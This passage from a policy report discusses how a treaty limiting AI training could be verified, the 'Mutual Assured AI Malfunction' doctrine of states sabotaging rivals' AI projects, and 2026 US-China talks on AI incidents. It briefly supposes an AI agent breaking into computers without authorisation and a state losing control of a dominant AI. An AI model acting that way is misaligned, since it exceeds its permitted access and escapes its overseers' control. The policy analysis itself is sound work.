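| 16 | 27 kilowatts | 2 years | Likely to be a challenge |

The problem is in the middle of the table, where a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could exceed the main limit in under two weeks, and nobody knows whether inspectors would find it. A training run far above the limit would need a much larger site or much more time, so the treaty is better at preventing big violations than small ones.

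Inspectors would also need to know how many chips to look for. Nuclear accounting starts from an initial inventory, but the number of chips already in China is uncertain. Epoch AI's low and high estimates of those smuggled in during 2024 and 2025 differ by about 1.3 million H100-equivalents. If China declared 99.9% of the central estimate of 660,000, the remaining 660 could perform 10²⁴ operations in 18 days. New chips would be much easier to count because so few factories make them.

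Once inspectors have found a chip, they still need to determine what it is doing. They could require cables that are too slow for training but fast enough to run a finished model. They could also measure power use and rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. Monitoring built into the chips would be less intrusive, but Scher and colleagues expect it to take two to five years to develop a version that could withstand a capable state's attempts to defeat it. Until then, inspectors would need constant physical access or would have to keep the chips switched off.

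Methods are the hardest thing to check, so the proposed treaty would monitor people instead. By the proposal's estimate, the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to interview. The treaty would also offer asylum to whistleblowers. These measures might expose a large secret laboratory, but they would probably miss three researchers with an unusual idea and ordinary computers. They would also place thousands of scientists under a kind of supervision that an authoritarian government could easily abuse.

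### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that states would honour a voluntary halt without verification and the threat of force. They think fear will restrain the great powers instead. If one state came close to building an AI that could dominate the others, its rivals would be in danger whether it controlled the AI or lost control of it. The rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. Expecting this, no state would try. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and say it already describes the position of the AI superpowers.

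They expect attacks to escalate in steps. Spies would learn about the project, and then insiders or hackers would quietly spoil the training data or make chips fail. If that didn't work, the rival could launch an open cyberattack on the cooling or power supply, then bomb the data centre or threaten targets unrelated to AI. Moving everything underground would be an impractical defence. They estimate that it would make construction take three to five times as long and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars.

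The threat can keep the peace only if each side knows that the other is willing and able to carry it out. Each side must also be able to tell a bid for dominance from a data centre that serves ordinary customers. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want governments to state in advance how they would escalate, build large data centres far from cities, and accept inspections. They suggest that AI systems could do some of the inspecting and report only whether a site complied, so that no human inspector would see its secrets. They also want governments to stop chip smuggling, because the threat may not deter extremists.

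Critics doubt that a government would recognise the moment to act. Superintelligence has no agreed definition, and leaders may not believe the warnings. States have also often let a rival cross a line they had called unacceptable, as when North Korea built its bomb. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that spying on most AI companies is easy because it takes little more than an unknown flaw in an office chat program or a phone. They add that the threat of sabotage gives a state leverage to demand inspections.

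That reply depends on weak security. A company that reached SL5 would be much harder to spy on or sabotage quietly, so its rivals might have to choose between doing nothing and attacking openly. Strong security against theft could therefore make this form of deterrence less stable.

Sabotage may also achieve little. Developers keep backups, so an attack might delay them by only a few months, and AI systems will probably get better at spotting tampering. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the standoff wouldn't last for decades. They want states to use the time to work out how to verify one another's restraint.

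A more fundamental objection is that MAIM could lead to war. Nuclear retaliation follows an attack that everyone can see. Under MAIM, a state has to act on uncertain evidence before its rival finishes, and it may feel that waiting another month is too risky. *Superintelligence Strategy* answers that better cyberattacks would make bombing unnecessary and that clear warnings would prevent misunderstandings. That would reduce the danger, but a state that thinks its survival is at stake may still resort to bombing if cyberattacks fail.

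The claim that MAIM already operates is hard to test. OpenAI has openly set a target date for an automated AI researcher, and no state is publicly known to have disabled an American training run in response. But training runs often go wrong without interference, so a company might not recognise successful sabotage.

### The US-China dialogue

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. At their Washington summit in September, they added a channel for reporting AI incidents. The US calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports.

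The September announcement left most practical questions open. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that it gave no starting date for the channel and didn't define which incidents count or what each side must disclose. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that a likely trigger is an AI agent breaking into computers in either country without authorisation. He says both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. Chris McGuire thinks the summit's limited results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

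On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides also expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reports that he expected Trump and Xi to advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, around the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November. On 16 November BIS released the rule on rented chips, which Bessent's department had helped write. Washington evidently means to discuss accidents while tightening the chip controls, and Beijing had not made dropping the controls a condition of the September agreement.

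### Terrorists and rivals

In May Bessent said the purpose of the talks was "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". China has the same interest, because a criminal with a dangerous model could attack a hospital in Shanghai as easily as one in Chicago. The two governments could agree to screen DNA orders, warn each other about stolen weights, and test models for the same dangers before anyone publishes them. Neither would have to slow its own research. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thinks discussing chip exports in separate meetings might also improve the atmosphere.

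Even so, the two aims sometimes conflict. A shared limit on publishing weights would hurt China more, since its companies depend on open release to win users and the leading American companies mostly don't. The US government can hardly share its best methods for protecting weights with China, the government it most suspects of wanting to steal them.

An agreement to keep dangerous models from terrorists would still need far less inspection than an agreement to limit training. A state that secretly exceeds a training limit may gain an advantage over its rival, so each side has to assume the other is tempted to cheat. Neither side gains by letting a terrorist have a model that can design a virus. A violation is more likely to come from neglect, such as when a ministry signs the agreement but never checks what its companies publish. The other government could often discover this by downloading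 the model and testing it.
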